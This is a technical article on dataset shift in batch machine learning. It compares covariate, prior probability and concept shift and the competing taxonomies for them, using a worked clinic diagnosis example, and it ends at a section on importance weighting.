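# Dataset shift and concept shift in batch learning: how models fail when deployment data differ from training data

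## Training data, deployment data and the ways they can differ

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer uses examples with known answers to derive a rule for predicting the answer in new cases. Each example pairs an input x (a patient's test result, the text of an email) with a label y (ill or healthy, spam or not). In batch learning, a developer gathers a fixed set of such pairs, trains a model on them once and then puts the model to use. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls this offline learning.

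The standard theory assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, but often they don't. Kouw (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner whose images differ from those of other scanners, so a system trained on the other scanners' images performs badly on the new ones. Any such mismatch is called dataset shift. It comes in several kinds, which harm performance to different degrees, and at least one of them can't be detected from the inputs alone.

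### Risk and the Bayes classifier

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, that is, the probability of each combination of the two. A classifier h assigns a label h(x) to every input. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction, and the simplest one, the 0–1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one. The risk of h is its average loss over the whole distribution:

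R(h) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y), summed over all x and y.

Under the 0–1 loss, the expected loss over the distribution P is the probability of a mistake. Since nobody knows P exactly, training instead minimises the average loss over the n available examples, called the empirical risk.

Suppose a clinic predicts illness from a single test, which is either positive or negative. Half the patients test positive (P(positive) = 0.5). Of those, 80% are ill (P(ill|positive) = 0.8), compared with 10% of those who test negative (P(ill|negative) = 0.1). A model that predicts "ill" after a positive test and "healthy" after a negative one is wrong for 20% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

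No classifier can beat that figure with this test. The Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input, has the lowest risk any classifier can reach, and in the clinic the model is the Bayes classifier. The remaining 15% arises because two patients with the same test result can have different diagnoses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses random labels of this sort in its theory because the simpler assumption of a fixed function y = f(x) leaves out label noise and hidden causes, both common in practice.

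Why should 15% on past patients mean 15% on future ones? As long as the distribution stays put, there is a good answer, and Kouw gives a standard version of it. If the developer chooses among |H| classifiers, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by no more than

√[ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

A single yes-or-no test allows only four classifiers, which follow the test, reverse it, call everyone ill or call everyone healthy. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5 percentage points for 1,000 patients and about 1.6 for 10,000. As Kouw points out, the inequality behind it relates a sample average only to the mean of the distribution that produced the sample. With data from ten million old patients, the clinic could estimate the 15% almost exactly but would learn nothing about patients from a different distribution.

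### Two ways to take a distribution apart

Call the distribution behind the training data the source, P, and the distribution of the cases that arrive in use the target, Q. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the two joint distributions: P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). That is a very broad definition. To get further one has to ask which part of the distribution changed, and a joint distribution comes apart in two ways:

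P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

The first version combines how common each input is with the rule linking inputs to labels, while the second combines how common each label is with the inputs that label tends to produce. In the clinic, 45% of patients are ill, and 89% of the ill (0.40/0.45) and 18% of the healthy (0.10/0.55) test positive. Either set of numbers gives the same joint distribution: 40% of patients are positive and ill, 10% positive and healthy, 5% negative and ill, and 45% negative and healthy.

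The choice between the two factorisations is a matter of convenience while the data distribution stays the same. It matters much more once the distribution changes, because changing one factor in one factorisation usually changes both factors in the other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore match the factorisation to the direction of cause. In credit card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines the label, so P(y|x)P(x) is the natural form. In medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so P(x|y)P(y) fits better. Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (MIT Press, 2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, that a model of P(y|x) can perform well in a stable setting whichever way the causes run. If the label causes the input, though, a change in the distribution of labels also changes P(y|x), and the model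 is no longer valid.

### One change at a time in the clinic

Three kinds of change have common names in the literature, though authors disagree about the exact definitions. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). Prior probability shift, also called label shift, changes P(y) but not P(x|y). Concept shift changes P(y|x). For problems in which inputs determine labels, its strict definition also requires P(x) to stay fixed. Each of these changes can happen at the clinic while the model stays the same.

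Suppose first that local doctors begin to run the same test themselves, and send on every patient who tests positive but only one in four of the rest. The clinic's share of positives rises from 50% to 80%. Selection by test result alone doesn't alter what a result means, so P(ill|positive) is still 0.8 and P(ill|negative) still 0.1. The error becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Has the model gone out of date? It hasn't: it is still the Bayes classifier, and 18% is the lowest error now on offer. The new mix of patients is just harder, since a positive result is a less certain guide than a negative one. Someone who saw only the test results would spot the change easily, and might well conclude, wrongly, that the model needed replacing. (With many possible inputs and a model too simple to fit the rule everywhere, covariate shift can do real harm, which is the case that reweighting the training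 examples is meant to correct.)

If an outbreak ends at the original clinic, illness might fall from 45% of patients to 10%, while the test still comes back positive for 89% of the ill and 18% of the healthy. False alarms then make up 0.9 × 0.182, or 16.4%, of all patients and missed cases another 1.1%, for an error of about 17.5%. That is close to the 18% error under the covariate shift, but the model now does worse than calling everybody healthy, which would give an error of only 10%. P(ill|positive) has dropped to about 0.35, so illness is no longer the more likely label after a positive test. The rule from input to label has changed even though the test and the definition of the disease have not, as Storkey's argument predicts.

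Positive test results fall from 50% to about 25%, a drop the clinic would easily notice but could not explain from the test results alone. A covariate shift to the same 25% would give an error of about 12.5% and leave the model optimal. The same test results are therefore compatible with a model that is more accurate than ever and with one that the clinic ought to stop using. To choose between the two explanations, the clinic needs either labels or some outside reason to believe that P(y|x) or P(x|y) has not changed.

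In the last case, the original patients and their test results stay the same, but the health authorities narrow the definition of the disease so that only 30% of the positives count as ill, while the 10% among the negatives is unchanged. The error in the clinic rises to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, twice the error from calling everybody healthy. Kouw gives a similar example in which a prognosis system sorts patients into "remission" and "complications", and doctors later start to count more things as complications.

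| | Positive tests | Ill | P(ill\|positive) | P(ill\|negative) | Model's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 15% | 15% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 66% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 18% | 18% |
| Prior probability shift | 25% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 17.5% | 10% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% | 20% |

This is by far the worst of the three for the model, and it cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Half the patients still test positive and the model still predicts "ill" for half of them, so only confirmed diagnoses would expose the problem. Gama and colleagues make the same observation about data that arrive over time. Kouw adds that adaptation is impossible here without labelled target data, because estimating P(y|x) requires observations of x and y together. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025),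 a study of models that predict students' performance, ranks this kind of change as perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised model estimates.

The numbers are chosen to make the point. A small enough concept shift would raise the error less than a large change in the inputs would. If P(ill|positive) had fallen only to 0.75, the error would have risen to 17.5% and the model would have remained the best available.

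### Batch learning and learning on a stream

A neighbouring field studies models that keep learning while in use. In the basic loop described by Gama and colleagues, the system predicts a label for a new example with its current model, computes the loss when the true label arrives some time later, and updates the model before the next example comes in. Storage is often limited. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) treats keeping all the data as infeasible and looks for classifiers that can process examples about as fast as they arrive. Researchers in this field use the term "concept drift" sometimes for any change in the joint distribution between two points in time and sometimes only for a change in P(y|x).

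The batch setting is simpler than a stream in one respect, because it has one source and one target, divided at the point where training stopped. On a stream, the analyst has to choose where to divide the data. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a bell curve whose mean climbs in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Analysts commonly split such a window in the middle, but each half then mixes several distributions. The average means of the two halves differ by about 5, while the first and last distributions differ by 10. Treating a deployment period as a single target distribution Q hides the same problem whenever the target keeps changing during that period.

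Batch learning is much worse off in another respect, because the labels for deployment data may never arrive. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested classifiers on 11 data streams, with each classifier predicting an example's label before receiving it, and found that traditional batch methods often beat methods built to handle drift. But some of those batch methods were retrained along the way, so the result doesn't show that models do well without retraining. Of the three versions of the random forest (a standard batch method that combines many decision trees), two retrained every 50 examples, one on the latest 50 and one on everything so far. Recent labels help a lot on such data. On the Electricity stream, a simple classifier called naive Bayes scored 76.3% on its own and 82.4% with a drift detector, while the trivial rule of repeating the last label seen scored 84.8%. The clinic could use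 that rule only if it learned each patient's diagnosis before the next patient arrived.

### Where the subject came from

The way a sample is collected can distort it, and statisticians studied this problem as selection bias or incomplete data long before machine learning researchers took an interest. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, "Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function". On his *LSIC Home Page*, which offers a small program dated December 1997 for fitting regressions under covariate shift, he explains the term as a change in the distribution of the covariates (the inputs) between the observed data and the population used to evaluate the fit.

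Shimodaira looked back on the term "covariate shift" in the closing chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Someone had asked after a talk in Tokyo why it had that name, and he took the question as proof that his attempt to indicate the context had failed. He called covariate shift only a special form of selection bias, simple enough to solve cleanly, and admitted that he had moved on to other research partly because he lacked a good application for it.

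Others had applications in mind. The volume grew out of a 2006 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and its preface opens with the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, during which the spam may have changed. The book grouped covariate shift and related problems under the name "dataset shift", but researchers kept using different terms. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues found the same basic idea called "changing environments", "contrast mining", "fracture points" and several other names. They also found a paper, co-written by one of them, that used "covariate shift" to mean a change in P(y|x), although the term usually means that P(y|x) stays the same.

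## How the kinds of shift are classified, and where the schemes disagree

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper to end this confusion over names, drawing on a list Amos Storkey published in 2009. Their definitions are now a common starting point, but they contradict one another in places, and later authors have kept only some of them.

### Storkey's six kinds of shift

Storkey's chapter in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues classifies shifts by how the data were generated. Each kind has a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and a darkened node marks the variable whose distribution differs between training and use.

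The list begins with simple covariate shift, as when a smoking ban changes people's habits but not the risk of lung cancer for someone with given habits. Prior probability shift comes next, as when spam becomes a larger share of the mail but looks the same as before. Sample selection bias arises when the training sample leaves out cases for a reason connected with the label. For instance, a survey at a railway station misses busy commuters who refuse to stop. With imbalanced data, the developer leaves out cases on purpose. Loan defaults are rare, so she discards most of the good loans to get a manageable training set, and then uses the model where defaults are rare again.

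Domain shift is a change in measurement. Some underlying quantity x₀ keeps its relation to the label, but the model only ever sees x = f(x₀), and f changes. Inflation does this to prices, and a change of lighting does it to colours in a photograph. Last comes source component shift, which Storkey thinks may be the most common of all. Here the data come from several sources whose proportions vary. Suppose 10% of one factory's products are faulty and 30% of another's, and nothing in the inputs reveals the factory. If the mix goes from 80:20 to 20:80, the fault rate for the same inputs rises from 14% to 26%, although neither factory has changed anything. (Storkey has two variants of this, one in which the strength of several influences changes and one in which each measurement is itself an average over a changing population.)

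The list is useful to someone who has to model the change, because each explanation of how the data changed suggests a repair. If two cameras render the same scene differently, one can look for the brightness correction that makes their pixel distributions match. But the kinds overlap. Imbalanced data is sample selection with known selection rates, and Storkey shows how to rewrite any sample selection bias as source component shift, by treating cases with the same chance of selection as one source. Moreno-Torres and colleagues noticed that concept shift isn't on the list, but the list covers it under other names, since both domain shift and a changing mix of factories can alter P(y|x).

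### The definitions of 2012

Moreno-Torres and colleagues replaced the six scenarios with a scheme that classifies shifts by whether the inputs cause the label (written X→Y) or the label causes the inputs (Y→X), and by which factor of the joint distribution has changed.

| | Inputs cause label (X→Y) | Label causes inputs (Y→X) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) changes, P(y\|x) fixed | not defined |
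| Prior probability shift | not defined | P(y) changes, P(x\|y) fixed |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) fixed | P(x\|y) changes, P(y) fixed |
| Other | both P(x) and P(y\|x) change | both P(y) and P(x\|y) change |

Concept shift therefore has two forms. When the inputs cause the label, P(x) stays fixed by definition, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone. It can be when the label causes the inputs, because P(x) may then change too. Suppose the clinic switches to a cheaper test that detects only 70% of the ill instead of 89%. Positive results fall from 50% to 41.5%, although nobody's health has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that moving every example in the same direction can cause concept shift, and recalibrating an instrument would move them this way. Much of what Storkey calls domain shift belongs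 to this second form.

The paper gives little attention to the bottom row of the table. It describes such cases as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Calling them impossible is fair if the developer has no target labels and makes no further assumptions. With enough target labels, the developer can always ignore the old data and train on the new. The claim of rarity is harder to accept, because the same paper says that people who attack spam filters and fraud detectors may alter the distribution arbitrarily, and that this tends to produce general dataset shift.

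### Selection as a cause of shift

Storkey counts sample selection bias as a kind of shift, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat it as a cause of shift, along with "non-stationary environments". These are differences in time or place, such as a change of season between two sets of satellite images. Separating causes from types is useful because one cause can produce several types of shift.

Let s = 1 when a case from the target population enters the training sample, and s = 0 when it doesn't. The training distribution is then

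P(x, y) = Pr(s = 1|x, y) · Q(x, y) / Pr(s = 1).

Everything depends on what drives s. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, three of them with names from the statistics of missing data:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): s depends on neither x nor y. The sample is smaller than the population but has the same distribution, so there is no shift.
- Missing at random (MAR): s depends on x alone. The selection factor cancels out of P(y|x), which stays the same while P(x) may change. This can produce covariate shift.
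- Missing at random-class (MARC), which the authors add for completeness: s depends on y alone. Now P(x|y) stays the same, and the result can be prior probability shift.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): s depends on x and y together, and any of the types can follow.

Credit scoring shows why the distinction matters. A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. Estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid is called reject inference. If the lender approved people by a formula based on the application form, and the new model uses the same form, the repayment data are missing at random (MAR). The lender still has the rejected applicants' forms, so it can estimate the chance of approval for each kind of applicant and weight the approved ones accordingly.

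Suppose instead that a loan officer meets the applicants. At every income level, half of them make a good impression, and 5% of those would default, compared with 25% of the rest. The officer approves only the applicants who make a good impression and records only their income. The lender's records then show a default rate of 5% at every income, while the rate among all applicants is 15%. The distribution of incomes is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. This is concept shift in its strict form, even though it results from the officer's selection and not from any change in the borrowers over time.

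The economist James Heckman found a way to correct for this without giving loans to rejected applicants, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes a linear model for the outcome, another for selection, and Gaussian errors that may be correlated. One first fits the selection model and uses its score z for each approved applicant to compute λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. λ is large for people whose approval was unlikely. One then adds λ as an input to the outcome model. The method needs a variable that affects approval but not repayment, perhaps which officer was on duty. If the same variables drive both, λ may largely duplicate the model's other inputs and correct very little.

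MAR selection is similar to covariate shift but more restrictive. Selection can only remove cases from the target population, so every input in the training data must also occur in the target, which covariate shift doesn't require. The paper concludes that a method for covariate shift should also work under MAR selection, while a method designed for MAR selection may fail under covariate shift. A lender that never approves anyone below a certain income has a different problem, since it has no repayment records for those applicants to reweight.

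### Testing the definitions

The table of definitions looks tidy, with each type changing one factor and keeping the other. But prior probability shift also changes P(y|x), as it did at the clinic when the outbreak ended. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, give the formula:

Q(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P(y′|x), where w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) and the sum runs over all labels y′.

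Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate prior probability shift with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves centred on 2 and −2. In the source, the classes are equally common and the curves have the same height at x = 0, so P(y=1|x=0) = 0.5. In the target, class 1 makes up 70% of cases. Weighting the classes by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 changes the probability to 1.4 × 0.5 / (1.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. Although P(y|x) changes, the best boundary between the classes moves only from 0 to about −0.11 with the paper's variance of 0.5, because the curves hardly overlap.

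The paper's closing summary defines prior probability shift as a change in P(y) while P(y|x) stays the same, but the definition in the body of the paper has P(x|y) staying the same. The paper's own example is not a prior probability shift under the closing definition. Worse, that definition would make every prior probability shift a covariate shift, because P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, so if P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only when P(x) does.

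It was probably a slip, but the summary contains others. For problems in which the label causes the inputs, it defines concept shift with P(x) fixed instead of P(y), which would exclude the clinic's cheaper test. It also uses "dataset shift" only for changes that don't fit the other types, although the paper begins by using the term for any difference between training and deployment data. The definitions in the body of the paper are the ones to use.

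Another of the paper's examples, meant to show a harmful covariate shift, has a more serious error. In the source, the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, again with variance 0.5. In the target, the right-hand curve moves to 0.5. P(y|x) is supposed to stay the same, yet the paper's plot shows the best boundary in a new place. Both can't be true, because the Bayes classifier depends only on P(y|x).

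If the right-hand class is class 1 and the classes are equally common, the source has P(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−6x)), which crosses 0.5 at x = 0. If the class itself moves, the target has Q(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x−2)), which crosses 0.5 at x = −0.5. At x = −0.25, the probability of class 1 rises from 0.18 in the source to 0.73 in the target, so the best label becomes class 1. The boundary moves, but only because P(y|x) has changed. The paper says that the input causes the label in this example, which puts it among the cases the paper considers impossible to solve.

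Sousa, Alexandre and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning*, state that if P(y|x) is the same in source and target, the optimal decision function is also the same. The example breaks this rule. They illustrate the rule with an input that takes five values from −2 to 2. In the source, the best threshold is 0, with an error of 22.5%. When the target has more cases at the two ends and P(y|x) stays fixed, 0 is still the best threshold and its error falls to 17.2%. In their contrasting case, P(x) stays fixed and P(y|x) changes, with the share of negative cases at the middle value rising from 50% to 78%. The best threshold moves to 1, with an error of 26.4%, compared with 34.7% for the old threshold.

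Screening by local doctors changed the mix of test results at the clinic but not what a result meant. Despite the resemblance, this isn't covariate shift under the 2012 definitions, because they reserve that term for problems where inputs cause labels, and here the disease causes the test result. For such problems the definitions consider how common each label is, P(y), and how inputs are distributed within each label, P(x|y). Both changed at the clinic. The ill went from 45% to 66% of patients, and the share of healthy patients with a positive test went from 18% to 47%. The case therefore belongs in the "impossible" row, even though the old model is still the Bayes classifier and needs no correction.

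*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) objects to the causal condition on more general grounds: real problems often mix both directions of cause, and many learning methods use only the correlations anyway. It proposes "covariate drift" for any change in P(x) and "pure covariate drift" for a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same. Dropping the causal condition seems right, since the direction of cause is good evidence about which factor is likely to stay stable but is less useful as part of a definition.

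The type of a shift also depends on which inputs are recorded. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that a covariate shift can stop being one when information about the inputs is lost. Suppose half of the clinic's positive results are weak and half are strong, and that 60% of patients with weak positives and all of those with strong positives are ill. Overall, 80% of patients with positive results are ill, as before. If strong results then fall to a quarter of positives, a clinic that records the strength of the result sees a covariate shift, while one that records only "positive" sees P(ill|positive) drop to 0.70. A prior probability shift remains one when weak and strong results are combined, because if their probabilities among the ill stay fixed, so does their sum.

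### One name, several meanings

Researchers on data streams mostly speak of "virtual" and "real" drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (November 2026) still defines virtual drift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, and real drift as a change in P(y|x). *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) doesn't require P(y|x) to stay unchanged under virtual drift, and adds that real drift commonly accompanies it. It also lists "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as other names for virtual drift. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) uses the terms "input drift" and "output drift". "Output drift" is a misleading name for a change in P(y|x), because the distribution of outputs can change under virtual drift too.

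*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift by P(x|y) instead, which reverses the classification of two of the clinic's cases. The end of the outbreak, which left the model worse than useless, becomes virtual drift, and the screening by local doctors becomes real drift even though the model stayed optimal.

The term "label shift" is also used inconsistently. Tasche lists it, along with "global drift", as another name for prior probability shift. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, use "label shift (or posterior shift)" for a change in P(y|x) with the same or similar P(x), which other statisticians call posterior drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses the term for a change in P(y) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, the same version as in the closing summary of 2012.

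*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) gives "covariant shift" as another name for it. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021), in *SHIFT15M*, which presents a dataset of fashion images, define concept drift as a change in P(y|x) or in P(x|y). Taken literally, that definition also covers nearly every covariate shift and prior probability shift. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call a change in P(y|x) "distributional shift", a phrase many others use for any mismatch between training and deployment data.

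| Name | What changes | What must stay fixed | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | most authors |
| Covariate shift | P(y\|x) | nothing stated | a 2009 paper quoted by Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Tasche |
| Label shift | P(y\|x) | P(x), at least roughly | Fan and colleagues |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(y\|x) | *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* |
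| Virtual drift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | *When Does Oversampling Help?* |
| Virtual drift | P(x) | P(x\|y) | *Learning from Data Streams* |
| Real drift | P(y\|x) | nothing | *When Does Oversampling Help?* |
| Real drift | P(x\|y) | nothing | *Learning from Data Streams* |
| Concept drift | P(x, y) | nothing | *Learning under Concept Drift* |
| Concept drift | P(y\|x) or P(x\|y) | nothing | Kimura and colleagues |
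| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Lemberger and Panico |
| Response shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Sousa and colleagues |
| Posterior drift | P(y\|x) | varies | statisticians |

Anyone comparing two papers on "label shift" should look for the formula before comparing the results.

### Schemes based on distributions

Sousa and colleagues classify shifts only by whether P(x) and P(y|x) change, without considering causes. A change in P(x) alone is covariate shift, a change in P(y|x) alone is response shift, and a change in both is complete shift. Every possible shift falls into exactly one of these categories, which is not true of Storkey's scheme or the 2012 scheme. The categories are useful for determining whether the old decision rule is certain to remain the best. It is under covariate shift, but it may not be under response or complete shift.

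This scheme has no separate category for prior probability shift. It classes the end of the outbreak as a complete shift, along with changes that nobody can repair without new labels, although the formula above repairs it once the clinic knows how common the disease now is. Partly for this reason, Lemberger and Panico keep prior shift as a separate case. They also add "subspace mapping", in which the objects are the same but an unknown change of coordinates has altered their description, as when they are photographed from a new angle. This is close to Storkey's domain shift.

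Kimura and colleagues give a more flexible definition. It divides the variables into an immutable set Z, whose distribution stays fixed, a mutable set W, whose distribution given Z may change, and the remaining variables V, whose distribution given W and Z stays fixed. The joint distribution becomes P(v|w, z) P(w|z) P(z), and only P(w|z) shifts. With no immutable variables, the definition gives covariate shift when W = x and prior probability shift when W = y. Making x immutable and y mutable gives concept shift with P(x) fixed, and swapping them gives concept shift with P(y) fixed. The definition covers all four of the named cases from 2012 with no condition on causes, and an author who uses it must state what stays fixed. It is probably the best choice for stating an assumption precisely.

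All of these schemes sort shifts into boxes, and real changes are often a mixture. Webb, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, measure the change in five distributions separately and call the result a drift map. For an unconditional distribution the measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). For P(y|x) they compute this distance at each x and average it, weighting each x by its mean frequency in the two periods. P(x|y) works the same way with the labels as weights. Applied to the clinic, the method gives these figures:

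| Clinic case | P(x, y) | P(x) | P(y) | P(y\|x) | P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by local doctors (covariate shift) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.17 |
| End of outbreak (prior probability shift) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Narrower definition (concept shift) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In each row, four of the five distributions have changed, and only the unchanged one identifies the type of shift. P(y|x) changes almost as much when the outbreak ends as when the health authorities redefine the disease. With real samples, none of the entries would be exactly zero, so an analyst would have to judge whether 0.02 is noise.

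Webb and colleagues also measure drift in individual inputs. In electricity data from two Australian states, they compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after. Drift in the inputs jumped on 2 May 1997, when trading between the states began. Three inputs that had been constant in the data until then accounted for most of the jump: the price in Victoria, the demand there and the power transferred between the states. In a set of airline flights, the measured drift depended on the time scale. Successive days differed a lot around weekends, but the first week as a whole was nearly the same as the second.

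A drift map is good for describing a change that has already happened, but it needs labels from both periods for every column except P(x). It also works poorly with many inputs. The total variation distance never shrinks as inputs are added, and small differences accumulate until almost any two periods look completely different. Numerical inputs first have to be grouped into bins (five in the paper), which loses some detail.

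### Shifts as interventions

Barboza and colleagues return to classifying shifts by their causes, with better tools than Storkey's small graphs. They start from a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and independent noise, and they treat a shift as an intervention on that model. A "soft" intervention replaces one function and keeps the arrows between variables, whereas a "hard" one sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its causes.

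Their taxonomy, from September 2026, has five types. Exogenous drift changes the distribution of a variable at the top of the causal graph. Endogenous drift changes how a later variable responds to its causes, and they call it target drift when that variable is the label. Confounder drift changes the distribution of something that influences both an input and the label. Structural drift adds or removes an arrow, as when a new tax begins to affect demand for a product.

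Unlike the 2012 scheme, this one allows some inputs to be causes of the label and others to be effects of it. This mattered in the paper's simulations, which tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning from streams of 20,000 examples, with a change every 2,000. Target drift usually lowered accuracy without changing the inputs. But in a graph where some inputs were effects of the label, it did little harm when the relationships were linear, apparently because the tree relied on those effects instead of the causes. Accuracy fell sharply when the arrow from the label to one such input was removed.

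The paper's mapping to the older terms is less convincing. It matches exogenous drift to a change in P(x) and the other four types to a change in P(y|x). But by its first proposition, endogenous drift away from the label doesn't change the probability of the label given all its direct causes. If the model's inputs are exactly those causes, such drift is a covariate shift.

Confounder drift is ambiguous in the same way. The paper gives the example of a treatment that goes mostly to severely ill patients. Suppose the treatment has no effect, so 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones recover with or without it. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. If half of all patients are severe cases, 58% of treated patients recover. If the share of severe cases falls to 20% and nothing else changes, 70% of treated patients recover. This is a change in P(y|x) for a model whose only input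 is the treatment, but a covariate shift if severity is also an input, as it was for the clinic when it recorded the strength of its positive results. This may be why the paper elsewhere says that confounder drift can reduce accuracy without a change in P(y|x), which contradicts its own table.

The taxonomy is most useful for building tests, because a researcher who knows the whole model can change one mechanism and observe the effects. It is much less useful for diagnosis. The paper measured how much the inputs changed, and how far the predictions of a model fitted to recent data differed from those of a model fitted to the original data. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raised both measures, and their effects on accuracy overlapped, although the paper concludes that each type of drift leaves a characteristic signature.

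The second measure can also mislead, because the fitted models were logistic regressions and the rule that generated the labels was not. A logistic regression fitted to such labels can change when the inputs move to a new region, even if P(y|x) stays the same. Barboza and colleagues accept that distinct patterns in the data don't by themselves identify the mechanism that changed. Identifying it requires either further assumptions, which real data seldom satisfy, or outside information such as experimental results.

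## Covariate shift and prior probability shift: changes that can be corrected without new labels

A developer who knows which of these two shifts has occurred can correct for it using only unlabelled inputs from the target. New labels are unnecessary because the developer knows which part of the distribution has stayed fixed. Both corrections are short calculations, but they give different results from the same data, so choosing the wrong one can be worse than making no correction.

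### Importance weighting

The developer wants to know the model's risk on the target but has labelled examples only from the source. Multiplying and dividing each term of the target risk by P(x, y) turns it into an average over the source:

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y)/P(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

In general, the ratio in brackets can't be computed because Q(x, y) is unknown. Under covariate shift, both joint distributions contain the same P(y|x), which cancels and leaves w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). This ratio, called the importance weight, depends only on inputs. To evaluate an existing model or train a new one, the developer multiplies the loss on each source example by w(x) and averages the results.

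After local doctors began screening patients, the share of tests at the clinic that were positive rose from 50% to 80%. Each positive patient in the old data now gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each negative patient gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The model is wrong for 20% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so its weighted error is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18. This is the correct target error, calculated without diagnosing any new patients.

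The estimate is less precise than it would be with 1,000 labelled patients from the target, because it leans on half of the data. If the loss varies about equally at every input, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to Σw²/(Σw)². For an unweighted average of n examples the same expression is 1/n, which suggests the definition of the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 1,000 old patients, half of them positive, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 500 × 2.56 + 500 × 0.16 = 1,360. The old patients are therefore worth about 1,000,000/1,360 = 735 new ones. (For this particular error rate the exact figure is nearer 690, since the model's mistakes are more common among the positives, which have the larger weight.)

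### Estimating the weights

The clinic can find its weights by counting. With dozens of inputs, estimating P(x) and Q(x) separately is very hard, but the developer needs only their ratio, and an ordinary classifier can supply it. She pools n_P source inputs with n_Q target inputs, ignores the real labels, and trains a classifier to predict which of the two sets each input came from. If π(x) is the predicted probability that x came from the target, Bayes' theorem gives

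w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) · π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

With 1,000 patients from each period, the clinic has 500 old positives and 800 new ones, so π(positive) = 800/1,300 and the odds are 800/500 = 1.6. For negatives, the odds are 200/500 = 0.4.

Xia, He and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification*, use a closely related method for datasets with missing entries. Their classifier uses the variables that every record has to estimate the probability that a record is complete, and they weight each complete record by 1 divided by that probability.

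Either way, the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just its decisions. Errors in those probabilities matter most where the target is much denser than the source. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, π = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and π = 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles an example's influence. Developers therefore often cap the largest weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

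### When weighting changes nothing

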